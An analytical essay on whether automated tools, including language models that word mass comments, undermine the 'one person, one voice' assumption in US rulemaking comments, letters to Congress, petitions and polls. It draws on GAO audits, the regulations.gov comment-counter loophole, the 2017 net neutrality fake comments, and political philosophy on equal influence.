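# Automated Tools That Multiply Voices and the Assumption of One Person, One Voice in Democratic Politics

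## Voting, speaking and how opinions are counted between elections

Citizens of a democracy make their wishes known by voting and, between elections, by writing to legislators, commenting on proposed regulations, signing petitions, posting online and answering pollsters. Officials, journalists and other citizens then judge what the public wants partly by counting. A regulation that draws 100,000 hostile comments looks unpopular, and a bill that fills a legislator's inbox looks important. Counting this way assumes "one person, one voice", meaning that each comment or letter comes from a different real person who holds the view it expresses. Automated tools now let one person or organisation add a great many apparent voices at little cost.

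### Votes and voices

The state limits how many votes each person can cast. In most countries, an election office keeps a register of eligible voters, poll workers mark off each person's name when they vote, and voting twice is a crime. The details vary (North Dakota, for example, has no voter registration), but the aim is always one ballot per person in each contest. The law also sets in advance how the count determines who wins the seat.

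A voice is any other expression of political opinion that people may count or weigh, and almost nothing limits how often a person can use it. The same person may write to an agency, a senator and a newspaper in one afternoon, ten times each. Officials have no register to check the names against. The total also has no fixed effect, since an official may give a thousand letters great weight or none. Comments, letters, signatures, likes and poll answers are all opinion signals, which are observable things that people use to infer what the public thinks. These signals differ a good deal in who counts them and how carefully anyone checks the names.

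### Comments on proposed regulations

The most formal of these channels is the US notice-and-comment procedure. Congress often legislates in broad terms and leaves federal agencies to write the detailed rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires agencies to invite public comment before issuing those rules. Agencies publish about 3,700 proposed rules a year, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

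1. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and give its terms or describe its subject. Since 2023 it must also link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words.
2. Anyone may send in "written data, views, or arguments". Most agencies take these through the website regulations.gov and by post, and some also accept email.
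3. Staff process what arrives. They may pick out duplicates, post comments on the public site and pass them to the agency's subject experts.
4. The experts read and group the comments, by hand or with software that sorts them by issue or keyword.
5. The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and there it must answer the significant comments. Courts take "significant" to mean that a comment raises a relevant point which, if true or if adopted, would require a change in the rule. One answer may cover any number of similar comments.
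6. The rule usually takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. If opponents sue, a court may overturn it because the agency ignored a significant comment.

Agencies issue many rules without following the procedure. The statute exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, grants, benefits and contracts, among other things, and an agency may skip notice for "good cause". GAO found that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. Some agencies had promised more consultation than the statute requires, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a trend of agencies dropping those promises.

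Agencies do almost nothing to check who commenters are. Commenters need not identify themselves, and the Act does not require agencies to verify the names they receive. GAO compared eight agencies' regulations.gov forms from December 2018. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) form had no field for a personal name or address, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau form required a first name, a last name and an organisation but accepted any text. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), a later audit of ten agencies, found that most comments at eight of them had no email address. Common Dreams reported that people who use the website must also solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software. Solving one suggests that the commenter is human, but it doesn't show who they are or how many times they have used the site before.

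Legally, a comment is not a vote, but people outside the agencies often treat comment totals as vote counts. In mid-2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, proposed new rules for federal grants. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* drew on an analysis of roughly 51,000 comments posted by July 9, about 94 percent of which opposed the proposal, and called the verdict on public sentiment clear.

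News outlets reported 500,000 comments on the same proposal. That figure came from a counter on regulations.gov that any commenter could inflate until September 2026. A person who attached a file could declare that it represented up to 999,999 people or entities, and the site added the declared number to its total. Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket (the file of documents and comments on a single proceeding) that had 310 comments. One submission raised the displayed total to more than a million by the next day.

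They had guessed that the true OMB figure was close to the about 50,000 comments already posted, which was too low. By October, OMB had posted 164,654 comments, while the displayed total was 496,606, according to Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the field on September 4 but left the old totals in place. A maintenance order for one model of Airbus still shows 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. Such cases seem rare. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, Marcum and Haddad found that the numbers received and posted mostly agreed.

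### How many comments there are

Published comments are a more reliable measure of long-term trends than the counter. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted 19.77 million published comments across 62,432 rulemaking dockets on regulations.gov.

| Years | Published comments per year, on average |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | about 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | about 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | 1.52 million |

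Some of the early growth came from agencies joining the site, which opened in 2003, and the dates on older comments are not always reliable. Agencies did not open more dockets to match the rise. Much of the total comes from a few very large dockets, which have become more frequent, though proposals still rarely draw 100,000 comments.

The series also omits many comments. EPA often posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones, so its published figures can fall far below what it received. It reported more than 4 million comments on its 2014 proposal to limit carbon emissions from power plants, while the averages above imply about 2.2 million published comments for all agencies on the site from 2008 to 2015. Other agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission, run their own comment systems. The commission's 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, the principle that internet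 providers should treat all traffic alike, drew more comments than Marcum and Paine counted on regulations.gov in total. It received more than 22 million, many of them fake.

### Letters, emails and calls to legislators

Legislators' offices keep their own count of constituents' opinions, mostly through junior staff and interns. *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum for people writing to Congress, describes the process. Staff check that a message comes from a constituent, log it, group it with similar messages, send a stock reply or draft a new one, and summarise the messages in a "mail report". According to a 2015 study that the guide draws on, about a third of reports list every issue with its number of contacts, and about half list only the top few. Only 11 percent separate contacts for and against. Half of the offices pass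 the report to the member of Congress. These figures are old, and the volume of messages has probably grown since.

The identity check really tests whether the address given is in the district. The contact form of Rep. Bera's office, for example, requires a name, street address, zip code, email address and phone number. Staff cannot easily tell from these details whether the person who lives at that address wrote the message.

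The tallies matter to offices because they are one of the few regular sources of information about opinion at home. Abernathy writes in *Managing constituent correspondence* that constituents' contacts inform both how representatives view their districts and how they act as legislators. But when Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, surveyed 1,000 citizens, he found that at most one in five had contacted their member of the House in the previous year. He gave the figure at a December 2025 hearing, printed as the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026). At the same hearing, Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, said Congress receives more than 81 million calls a year.

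### Petitions, planning, posts and polls

A petition's organiser usually collects and counts the names, then gives the official a total. Checks range from none to the modest ones on the UK Parliament's petition site, where signatories give a name and postcode and confirm an email address. On that site, 10,000 signatures bring a government reply, and at 100,000 a committee considers the petition for debate. In the US a petition may enter a docket as a single comment. According to Outdoor Life, the conservation group Ducks Unlimited filed one with 100,277 signatures in a US Fish and Wildlife Service docket on drainage. The level of participation in that docket therefore looks very different depending on whether a reader counts records or signatures. The people-represented field on regulations.gov had a legitimate use in such cases.

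Planning consultations work on a smaller scale. In England a local council must publicise an application to build and consider the written responses. Councils commonly ask for a name and address but rarely verify them. The decision is supposed to rest on planning grounds such as traffic or loss of light, but the number of objections can affect who makes it, since many councils have sent an application to a committee of elected councillors once objections passed a set threshold. National legislatures also consult online. According to *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Wilson, 2025), Brazil's Chamber of Deputies runs electronic polls on draft bills, collects detailed remarks from the public (tens of thousands on some bills), and uses software to group them by theme for the deputies.

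Social media platforms automatically count likes, shares and followers and display the totals publicly. These counts help determine which posts a platform shows to more people, and journalists and politicians treat them as a rough sign of what the public cares about. Opening an account typically takes an email address or a phone number, and one person can hold several accounts.

Pollsters ask people for their opinions instead of waiting to receive them. They choose whom to ask, or at least weight the answers so that the sample resembles the population, and then estimate what everyone thinks, including people who would never write a letter. A poll that draws its sample from addresses or phone numbers has some tie to real households. Many online polls instead use panels of volunteers who sign up for small rewards, and the pollster depends on the details people enter about themselves and on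 software that looks for suspicious answers. Governments, parties and the press treat the results as the closest substitute for a vote between elections.

### Organised voices and automated ones

People have long organised to be heard through these channels. In a mass comment campaign, an organisation gets many people to send the same or similar messages to a public body. Prasad notes in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* that the sponsors range from environmental and labour groups to the companies that a rule would regulate. Such a campaign may be entirely honest. Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means making an organised or paid campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people.

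Balla and colleagues (2022), in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, consider two kinds of submission besides mass comments. A falsely attributed comment is submitted under the name of someone who did not write or approve it. A computer-generated comment is one that software wrote or submitted, whether or not a real person approved it. A single comment can be both.

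Much of the organising now uses advocacy software, commercial services that recruit supporters and help them send messages to officials. The House of Representatives gives these vendors a separate delivery route, partly so that letters from individuals don't get lost among bulk mail (*Communicating with Congress*). Regulations.gov had a similar route that let groups submit comments collected on their own websites, but the General Services Administration (GSA) disabled it in 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025).

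The newest tool is the language model, an AI system that produces text on request. A campaign that once sent 10,000 identical letters can now use one to word the same opinion differently in each letter. Ken Ward, who leads the House's digital services team, told the December 2025 hearing that citizens and advocacy groups were already using AI to reach and influence Congress.

Automated tools that multiply voices may undermine the assumption of one person, one voice. Whether they do, and how much it matters, depends partly on facts: how often an apparent voice has no separate, consenting person behind it, whether the people counting can tell, and whether larger numbers change what officials decide or what citizens believe. It also depends on how much the assumption was worth before these tools existed. Some people have always spoken more often and more loudly than others, and officials do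 not have to follow a count of comments. The software used to invent supporters also helps real people who seldom wrote to anyone before.

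## What "one person, one voice" means, and whether it was ever true

"One person, one voice" can express a moral demand, a claim about how politics works, or a way of counting. People who argue about fake comments often switch between these meanings without noticing, but an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

- As a norm, it means that each person should have an equal chance to influence political decisions.
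- As a description, it means that people's voices do carry equal weight.
- As a rule of inference, it means that a reader may take a thousand voices for a thousand people who hold the view they express.

Officials and journalists rely on the rule of inference whenever they treat a comment total as a measure of opposition. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, appealed to the norm in a Washington Post op-ed on software that can pass for real commenters. In a passage that appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *'Grassroots' bot campaigns are coming. Governments don't have a plan to stop them* (2021), they wrote that any remedy will let in some fake comments or block some real ones. They found this hard to reconcile with "the democratic commitment to hear each voice equally".

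Each reading can fail while the other two hold. Suppose all 100 adults in a village send the council ten letters each about a new bypass, and the clerk gives every letter the same weight. Everyone has an equal chance and an equal weight, but a councillor who assumes the 1,000 letters came from 1,000 people overestimates the number of writers by a factor of ten. Now suppose each villager sends one letter, and the clerk passes on only those on headed paper. The number of letters sent matches the number of people, and the clerk should have treated the letters alike, but they did not carry equal weight.

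Breaking the norm does not refute it. The norm fails only if an equal chance of influence is the wrong thing to want. Perhaps the bypass will run past ten houses, and the people who live in them should have more say than everyone else. If so, a village where each adult wrote once and the clerk weighed all the letters equally would fit the description and the rule of inference, but would still have made the decision in the wrong way.

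### Why equal votes do not lead to equal speech

The phrase echoes "one person, one vote", the principle that the US Supreme Court applied to state legislatures in Reynolds v. Sims (1964). Alabama had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, and some of its state senators represented about 41 times as many people as others. The Court held that districts in both chambers must have roughly equal populations, because a vote counts for less in a more populous district. The US Senate is a large exception, since every state has two seats regardless of population. According to the political scientist Sidney Verba (2006), in *Fairness, Equality, and Democracy*, a vote for senator in Wyoming has 70 times the weight of one in California.

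Each person gets at most one vote, and some countries also set a minimum by making voting compulsory. To equalise speech in the same way, a government would need both a maximum and a minimum. Verba finds it hard to imagine a law limiting how much people can say or how many letters they can write, and thinks that forcing people to attend meetings or give to campaigns would seem authoritarian.

Verba distinguishes two things that political activity gives officials, information about what citizens need and want and pressure to act on it. Giving each person's voice equal weight makes some sense for pressure but much less for information, because one letter that points out a real error in a draft regulation deserves more attention than a thousand that don't. Agencies' duty to answer significant comments follows the same logic.

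American law has also kept the two apart. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending and rejected the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder. In *Money in Political Campaigns and Modern Vote Dilution* (2005), the law professor Mark Alexander tried to reconnect them, reading the voting cases of the 1960s as embracing equality of political participation in general and using them to argue for campaign finance reform. The Court has since moved the other way, most famously in Citizens United (2010), which freed corporations and unions to spend on election advertising.

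### Should influence be equal?

Philosophers disagree about whether the norm is right and what it should equalise. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, a 1989 lecture, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a person's impact from their influence. Impact is the difference someone can make alone, by voting or choosing. Influence also includes the difference they make by leading others to believe or vote as they do. Equal impact requires one vote each and districts of equal population. Dworkin thought this was too weak to capture what people want from democracy, because a citizen whom the government censors has as much impact as anyone else, as does a citizen too poor to buy one copy of a newspaper that a rich neighbour controls.

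Dworkin rejected equal influence as an ideal. He offered two explanations of why many people object to the political influence of a Rockefeller. They may think that nobody should have so much more influence than others, whatever its source, or that nobody should have so much more money, and that the influence is an especially bad result. To separate the two, Dworkin imagined a society that had already distributed wealth fairly. Some people there would still have more influence, because they spent more of their equal share on campaigns, studied harder, or lived in a way that made others trust them. Dworkin saw nothing wrong with that. He argued that if people held back for fear of persuading too many others, their campaigning would be "a pointless minuet of deference" and they would not be acting on their convictions.

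For Dworkin, then, whether influence is acceptable depends mainly on its source. A respected scientist whose one letter changes an agency's decision has a lot of influence, but it comes from a good source. Someone who gets the same result by inventing supporters relies on deception, which would be objectionable even if everyone had the same income. A person can therefore reject equal influence as an ideal and still object to multiplied voices.

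In later work Dworkin argued that political equality should concern what governments do for people, because equal influence is so hard to define and measure. Verba replies that equal results are even harder to measure, because citizens disagree about whether a flat tax or a progressive one treats them equally. Giving citizens an equal voice does not require settling such disputes. It also lets people who lose a political decision try to reverse it. People burdened by an unfair income tax can campaign to repeal it, but a poll tax that keeps them from voting also takes away one of their means of repealing it.

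The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson argue that citizens should have an equal opportunity for influence. The philosopher Fabienne Peter quotes their definition, from a 1997 essay, in *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*. Differences between citizens must not give anyone an unfair advantage, so that nobody takes part under coercion. They also must not put anyone at an unfair disadvantage, so that everyone has the personal resources to take part effectively. Those resources include the capacity to form authentic preferences, the effective use of cultural resources, and basic cognitive skills. Because poverty can damage these resources, Knight and Johnson conclude that a democracy must limit economic and social inequality.

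Peter objects that this settles too much in advance. If equal opportunity requires a particular kind of schooling, citizens can no longer freely debate whether that schooling is biased. A less demanding standard, based on rights and a basic share of resources, gives citizens more to decide but may leave out people who have rights they cannot use. Peter leans cautiously towards this standard. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a later book by Knight and Johnson, adds free time to what citizens need and judges that society is far from giving everyone even a "non-farcical minimum of opportunity".

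Other philosophers start from citizens' standing towards one another. Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, begins with the fact that people disagree about justice, so no law will look fair to everyone. A society can still treat people as equals in a way that each can see, by giving each an equal say, liberal rights and an economic minimum. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP 2025) describes the ideal in similar terms, and counts equal capacities to deliberate and negotiate as part of an equal say, alongside equal voting power. Christiano also thinks that equal votes are not enough. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* quotes an earlier argument of his that society is less likely to advance the interests of groups silenced in public debate, even when their votes are equal.

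Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None II* (2014) that democracy is valuable as part of what makes people social equals, with nobody above anybody else, rather than as a way to give people what they want. On this view, a citizen with far more opportunity than others to influence decisions is a kind of superior, even if they use that opportunity kindly.

Christiano argues that citizens must be able to see that they are treated as equals. If nobody can tell whether 10,000 letters came from 10,000 people or from one, then someone who wrote a single letter cannot see whether officials have treated them as an equal.

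Equality may also be the wrong measure. Verba repeats a line, supposedly from a Green Bay Packers player, that the football coach Vince Lombardi treated all his players equally, "like dogs". Citizens also have equal influence in a country that ignores all of them. *Having Enough of a Say* uses this problem to argue that the standard should be whether each person has enough say, and finds good reason to think that this standard would also justify one person, one vote. Under it, a few loud speakers do harm only if they leave others with too little say.

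### Who takes part and who is heeded

The obvious objection to worrying about automated voices is that no democracy has ever come close to equal voice. Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady documented this for the United States in *Voice and Equality* (1995), using a 1990 national survey to compare people at the two ends of the income scale.

| Political activity | Family income under $15,000 | Family income of $75,000 or more |
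|---|---|---|
| Voted | 52% | 86% |
| Contacted an official | 25% | 50% |
| Took part in a protest | 3% | 7% |
| Gave money to a campaign | 6% | 56% |

Voting was the most equal of these activities in relative terms, and giving money was by far the least equal. Richer people also protested more, even though protest might seem to be for people with no other way to be heard. Verba finds that advantages mostly accumulate across channels, because the same people have the money, skills, connections and motivation for nearly all of them. This makes it harder for a group with little voice in one channel to make up for it in another, for example by going to court when legislators ignore it.

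The internet did not change this pattern much in its early years. Schlozman, Verba and Brady's *Weapon of the Strong?* (2010) analysed a 2008 Pew Research Center survey and found that about a third of people with incomes of $100,000 or more had taken part in at least two political activities online, compared with roughly one in ten of those with incomes under $20,000. Representation by organisations is also unequal. Their book *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012) found that businesses and their associations made up about half of the organisations represented in Washington, while those that provide social services or speak for the poor made up around 1 percent.

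People who participate equally may not have equal influence, since officials may respond to some and ignore others. In *Political Inequality*, the sociologist Jeff Manza (2021) separates unequal input into policymaking from unequal policy results. The best-known study of results is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002 that pollsters had asked the public about, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. The government adopted about 18 percent of changes when one in five affluent Americans supported them, and about 45 percent when four in five did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the average citizen's support made almost no difference to whether a change was adopted.

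Critics have attacked that last step. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. They disagreed on only 185, and on those the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. When two groups mostly want the same things, it is hard to tell statistically which one the government is following. The evidence shows that affluent people's views predict policy better than average people's do, but it doesn't establish that average citizens have no influence.

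Good Authority's *Economic inequality and political power* cites the political scientist Larry Bartels, who studied how closely US senators' votes followed the views of their richer and poorer constituents. Differences in turnout, political knowledge and contacting officials accounted for little of the inequality he found. The poor are unusual in how seldom they vote or work on campaigns, but it is the affluent who have unusual influence, and they differ from other people mostly in having more money. Most of the inequality would probably have remained even if rich and poor had written to their senators equally often.

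Some conservative writers doubt that wealth is the main problem. The Heritage Foundation's *Does Rising Income Inequality Threaten Democracy?* argues that closeness to power depends less on income than on where people went to college, where they live and whom they know. Law & Liberty's *The Rich Do Not Distort Democracy as Much as Other Groups* argues that if the rich lost influence, other organised groups would gain most, because most citizens follow politics too little to press their views. Both articles dispute who has the extra influence, but accept that influence is uneven.

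### What the objection leaves standing

All this shows that "one person, one voice" is inaccurate as a description of politics, but it doesn't refute the norm, because the fact that people have unequal chances to be heard doesn't mean they should. Verba thinks full equality of voice is impossible and would have some drawbacks, but is still worth pursuing.

The rule of inference also holds, for a different reason. Unequal influence affects what officials do with the count of speakers without making the count wrong. A donor's phone call may move a senator more than 10,000 letters do, but the senator still knows that one person called. If the letters are genuine, the senator also knows that 10,000 people cared enough to write, and may feel uneasy about siding with the donor.

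A false count can also manipulate people. Under the test in Christiano's *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, manipulation is wrongful when one person leads another to a belief through flawed reasoning, knowing that it will work because the other cannot see or correct the flaw, and the two have conflicting aims. The flaw may simply be a false premise. Someone who sends 1,000 letters under invented names creates the false premise that 1,000 people wrote. An official can discount a donor's opinion because it comes from a donor, but has no reason to discount letters that appear to come from ordinary constituents.

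This reply to the objection has one weakness, which is that rich speakers do not always appear as themselves. Companies and wealthy donors were paying for campaigns in the name of citizens' committees long before language models existed, so the rule of inference was already unreliable in places. The reply shows only that unequal voice and false counts are separate problems, and that the long history of unequal voice does not excuse false counts.

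People also often draw a broader conclusion from the rule than it supports. A thousand genuine letters show that a thousand people hold a view, but they are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks, because people choose whether to write. Verba argues that a truly representative survey would give a better picture of the public than any system of voluntary participation, though almost no survey is truly representative, and people might not accept decisions based on a sample. Answering a pollster also does less than political activity to teach people about politics or make them feel part of a community.

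An accurate count of self-selected people is still useful. An official who knows that landlords write more often than tenants can allow for that when reading 900 letters from landlords and 100 from tenants. If the 900 letters might have come from six landlords, the official can only guess how much to correct.

### A billionaire, a union leader and a daily letter-writer

Suppose a billionaire spends $20 million on signed television advertisements against a proposed tax. The description plainly fails. Philosophers would disagree about whether the norm does. Knight and Johnson would see an unfair advantage and Kolodny a threat to equal standing, while Dworkin would first ask whether the billionaire acquired so much money justly. The rule of inference holds, because viewers see one person's opinion many times and have no reason to take it for many people's. If the advertisements persuade 50,000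 viewers to write to Congress, those letters still come from 50,000 people who hold the view. But if the billionaire signs as "Families for Fair Taxes", viewers may well think the advertisements speak for many people when they come from one.

A union leader who speaks for 100,000 members poses the opposite problem. Counting the leader as one person would undercount, as with the Ducks Unlimited petition, but counting the leader as 100,000 people may be just as wrong. Members may have joined for better wages and hold very different views on the bill, and Verba calls the question of whom organisations really represent complex and hard to measure. If 60,000 members voted in a union ballot and 55 percent supported the leader's position, the leader would have 33,000 known supporters. An official can ask how many members support the position, because the leader openly claims to speak for others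 and the union knows who its members are.

If 20,000 of those supporters also write letters and the official adds them to the leader's total, the count is wrong again, even though nobody has lied. The political theorist Ana Tanasoca, in *Against Bot Democracy*, calls this kind of error epistemic double-counting.

Unions probably bring politics closer to one person, one voice. Verba describes them as the main institution for organising less advantaged workers in the United States, and thinks their decline has made political voice more unequal. A rule that allowed each person to speak only for themselves would look even-handed, but it would weaken those workers' voice more than a billionaire's.

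A retired teacher who writes to the same member of Congress every day about a local airport probably doesn't violate the norm. John Rawls, whose work Peter draws on, asked only that people who are similarly gifted and motivated have roughly equal chances of influence, and the teacher is more motivated than the neighbours. Verba observes that people mind unequal time much less than unequal money, although a neighbour with two jobs and small children might disagree. The daily letters may not give the teacher more influence anyway, because staff who recognise the handwriting may stop reading them.

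The rule of inference fails, though, if the office counts contacts instead of people. A mail report listing 365 contacts about the airport would suggest a small movement, when one persistent teacher sent them all. The teacher signed every letter with the same name and address, so a clerk could correct the count in a few minutes by sorting the letters by sender. If the teacher had used 365 different names, the sorted list would still have appeared to show 365 people.

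## What counts as multiplying a voice

A teacher who writes to Congress under 365 names has plainly multiplied a voice. It is less clear what to think of someone who signs a letter to get a gift card, or who asks a language model to write one. A multiplied voice comes either from someone whose opinion is already in the count or from someone speaking for people who did not agree to it. An ordinary voice passes four tests:

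1. The person exists.
2. The person agreed to the message.
3. The person holds the view that the message expresses.
4. The person counts only once.

The inference from a thousand voices to a thousand people who hold a view requires that each person exists, holds the view and is counted only once. Consent is a further requirement. Suppose a woman signs a petition against a bypass for herself and for her husband, who is abroad and hates the plan as much as she does. The petition gives the right number of opponents, but she decided for him that he would speak, and he may have had reasons to stay quiet, such as a job with the council. Requiring consent also helps keep the count accurate, because a campaign that signs for 10,000 strangers on a mailing list is guessing what each of them thinks, whereas the woman knows her husband's view.

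The fourth test applies within a single count. Someone who writes to both an agency and a senator about the same rule adds one voice to each count, and neither count is wrong.

A clerk can catch many repeats by sorting the names. To check consent, someone has to ask the apparent senders, as GAO did in 2021 when it surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments. Belief is the hardest to check because only the senders know what they think, and some have given the issue little thought.

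### Invented people, borrowed names and form letters

Invented people fail the first test and therefore all the others. Inventing them is an old trick, and The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) cites Shakespeare's Cassius, who fakes letters to Brutus in several handwritings to make them look like they came from several citizens. Software makes this much faster. In the 2017 net neutrality proceeding, a 19-year-old student used it to generate names for millions of comments, according to the Federalist Society's *Deceased Commenters and Other Problems*.

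A campaign that uses real names without permission passes the first test but fails the second. For example, some residents whose names appeared on emails to Southern California's air quality regulator later said they had not sent them. Real names are more useful to a cheat than invented ones because they come with real addresses that will pass a check.

People can also give permission without realising it. Balla and colleagues quote a description of the net neutrality comments as including some from "people who unwittingly gave permission for their comments to be posted". Suppose a website asks for a name and email address to enter a draw for a phone, and the small print lets the site's owner send comments on the entrant's behalf. The entrant has accepted the terms without agreeing to the message. A practical test is whether the entrant would recognise the comment if the agency telephoned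 to ask about it.

Someone who reads a letter and agrees to send it has consented, even if they also want the gift card. But the gift card causes trouble with the third test, because it gives people a reason to sign whatever the letter says. Similarly, a group that pays a supporter's bus fare to a hearing helps a real opinion get there, but a group that hires an actor to applaud adds a voice with no opinion behind it. People watching the hearing can't easily tell the supporter from the actor.

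One person posting repeatedly fails only the fourth test, whether they sign every message, like the retired teacher, or spread their posts over several accounts.

Form letters normally pass all four tests, though a critic might object that the organiser chose the words and that many supporters first heard of the rule from the organiser's email. *Public Pressure*, a study by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, largely confirms those facts. Judge-Lord used text-matching methods like those that detect plagiarism to link millions of comments from 2005 to 2020 to the campaigns behind them. Most comments came from organised campaigns, and 100 organisations mobilised more than 80 percent of them. Judge-Lord compares such comments to petition signatures and notes that many people may learn about an issue and take a position on it only because of a campaign.

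The position is still theirs. The third test is whether people hold a view, however they came by it, and plenty of voters make up their minds after reading a party's leaflet. A better objection is that some supporters click "send" without reading the letter, which may show trust in the organisation more than any opinion about the rule.

### The three official categories

US officials usually sort these comments differently. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency, recommends improvements to how other agencies work. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) uses the three categories in the title. It counts any large volume of public submissions, organised or not, as mass comments, and calls a comment computer-generated only if its "substantive content" came from software. The table lists these categories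 alongside the four tests.

| Case | Exists? | Agreed? | Holds the view? | Counts once? | Official category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | No | No | No | No | Falsely attributed, loosely |
| Real name used without consent | Yes | No | Unknown | Usually | Falsely attributed |
| Consent through a misleading form | Yes | No | Unknown | Usually | Unclear |
| Consent in return for a prize | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Usually | None |
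| Paid supporter | Yes | Yes | Depends | Usually | None |
| One person posting repeatedly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mass, if there are enough posts |
| Form letter | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Mass |
| AI-written text that a person approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Computer-generated |

The categories match the tests poorly because ACUS designed them to help agencies process comments. It expressly declined to address how much weight, if any, the number of comments on each side should have. A million identical letters and a million forged ones are both difficult for an agency to process, but only the forged ones falsify the count.

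Advocacy groups worried that agencies would equate comments from the public at large with fraudulent ones, and they objected in a joint statement, Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*. The final recommendation says that covering the three types together does not mean agencies should treat them alike. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, a bill that passed the House, describes mass comments as "a vital part of the regulatory process".

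People who helped ACUS with the project still disagreed about what mass comments are worth. The Regulatory Review reports that some wanted agencies to discourage them because rulemaking is not a referendum, while others thought the comments could show what the public values and how readily people would comply with a rule. All agreed that stealing someone's identity was wrong.

ACUS defines falsely attributed comments as those "attributed to people who did not submit them", which, read literally, leaves out comments from invented people. Balla and colleagues include any comment submitted under a false identity. Invented people are a bigger problem for the remedy ACUS recommends, which is that agencies let people report comments that falsely carry their names and ask for their removal. That may help someone whose name a campaign has used without permission, but when the name is invented, there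 is no such person to report the comment.

### Why machine writing breaks none of the tests

The four tests don't depend on who chose the words. Suppose a farmer tells a language model what is wrong with a proposed drainage rule, reads the draft, corrects it and sends it. The message passes all four tests because the farmer exists, agreed to it, believes it and sent it once. Politicians use speechwriters, and companies file comments written by their law firms, but no one thinks this adds to the number of people speaking.

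Richard Revesz, who was then running the White House office that reviews regulations, acknowledged this use in *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024), giving the example of someone new to rulemaking who uses generative AI to draft a comment. He defined computer-generated comments as those that a computer tool generates "in part or in full". This definition is much wider than the ACUS one, and could cover a letter that someone wrote alone and then asked a chatbot to shorten.

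The wider definition does not fit well with some of the 2021 advice. ACUS advised agencies, where feasible, to flag comments they had identified as computer-generated, or to display or store them separately. An agency that followed this advice using Revesz's definition would set the farmer's comment apart but leave a neighbour's form letter in the main docket, even though both pass the same tests.

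Even a comment with no person behind it can be useful. Some participants in the ACUS project pointed out that bots could find typos, broken links and wrong legal citations in proposed rules. An agency can correct a citation without knowing who noticed the mistake, but it shouldn't count the bot as a member of the public.

Software matters to the count mainly because it makes the other failures easy to commit. ACUS notes that automation can remove people from the process altogether, when a program both writes comments and submits them repeatedly. But the student's comments were false because the people named on them did not exist, and handwritten comments under a hundred invented names would have been false for the same reason.

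### The counter on regulations.gov

The regulations.gov counter is a harder case because, until September 2026, submitters could raise its total by declaring how many people an attached file represented. The experiment in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* added almost a million voices to one docket's total this way, without invented names or forged letters, but only one extra comment appeared in the docket.

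Some groups treated the comment total on the OMB grants proposal as a number of people. Environmental Protection Network's press release *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted in Response to Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026) said the group had joined hundreds of thousands of others in commenting. Climate Reserve's *What a Comment Period Can’t Count* called a comment period "an unusually literal measurement instrument" that counts people comment by comment.

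The displayed total was 331,952 higher than the roughly 165,000 comments OMB had posted by October. Marcum and Haddad did not trace the difference to particular submissions, but it may have arisen in the last four days of the comment period. Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments* reported more than 98,900 comments on July 9. The total was 496,769 when the comment period closed on July 13, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), so it had risen by almost 400,000 in four days. People do rush to comment before a deadline, but if the July 9 figure was accurate and OMB later posted nearly everything it received, only about 66,000 comments arrived in those days.

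A prankster could have typed in the rest, or it could have been a coalition that delivered a petition with 330,000 signatures just before the deadline. If it was the coalition, half a million would have been far too high as a count of comments but roughly right as a count of people.

Even when a membership group fills in the field honestly, the number it enters determines whether it multiplies a voice. Suppose a group has 100,000 members, and 40,000 of them signed its letter. If the group entered 40,000, it multiplied nothing, provided that the signers did not also send their own comments. The signers are real people who agreed to the letter and presumably believe it. Without the field, the site would have counted all 40,000 as one.

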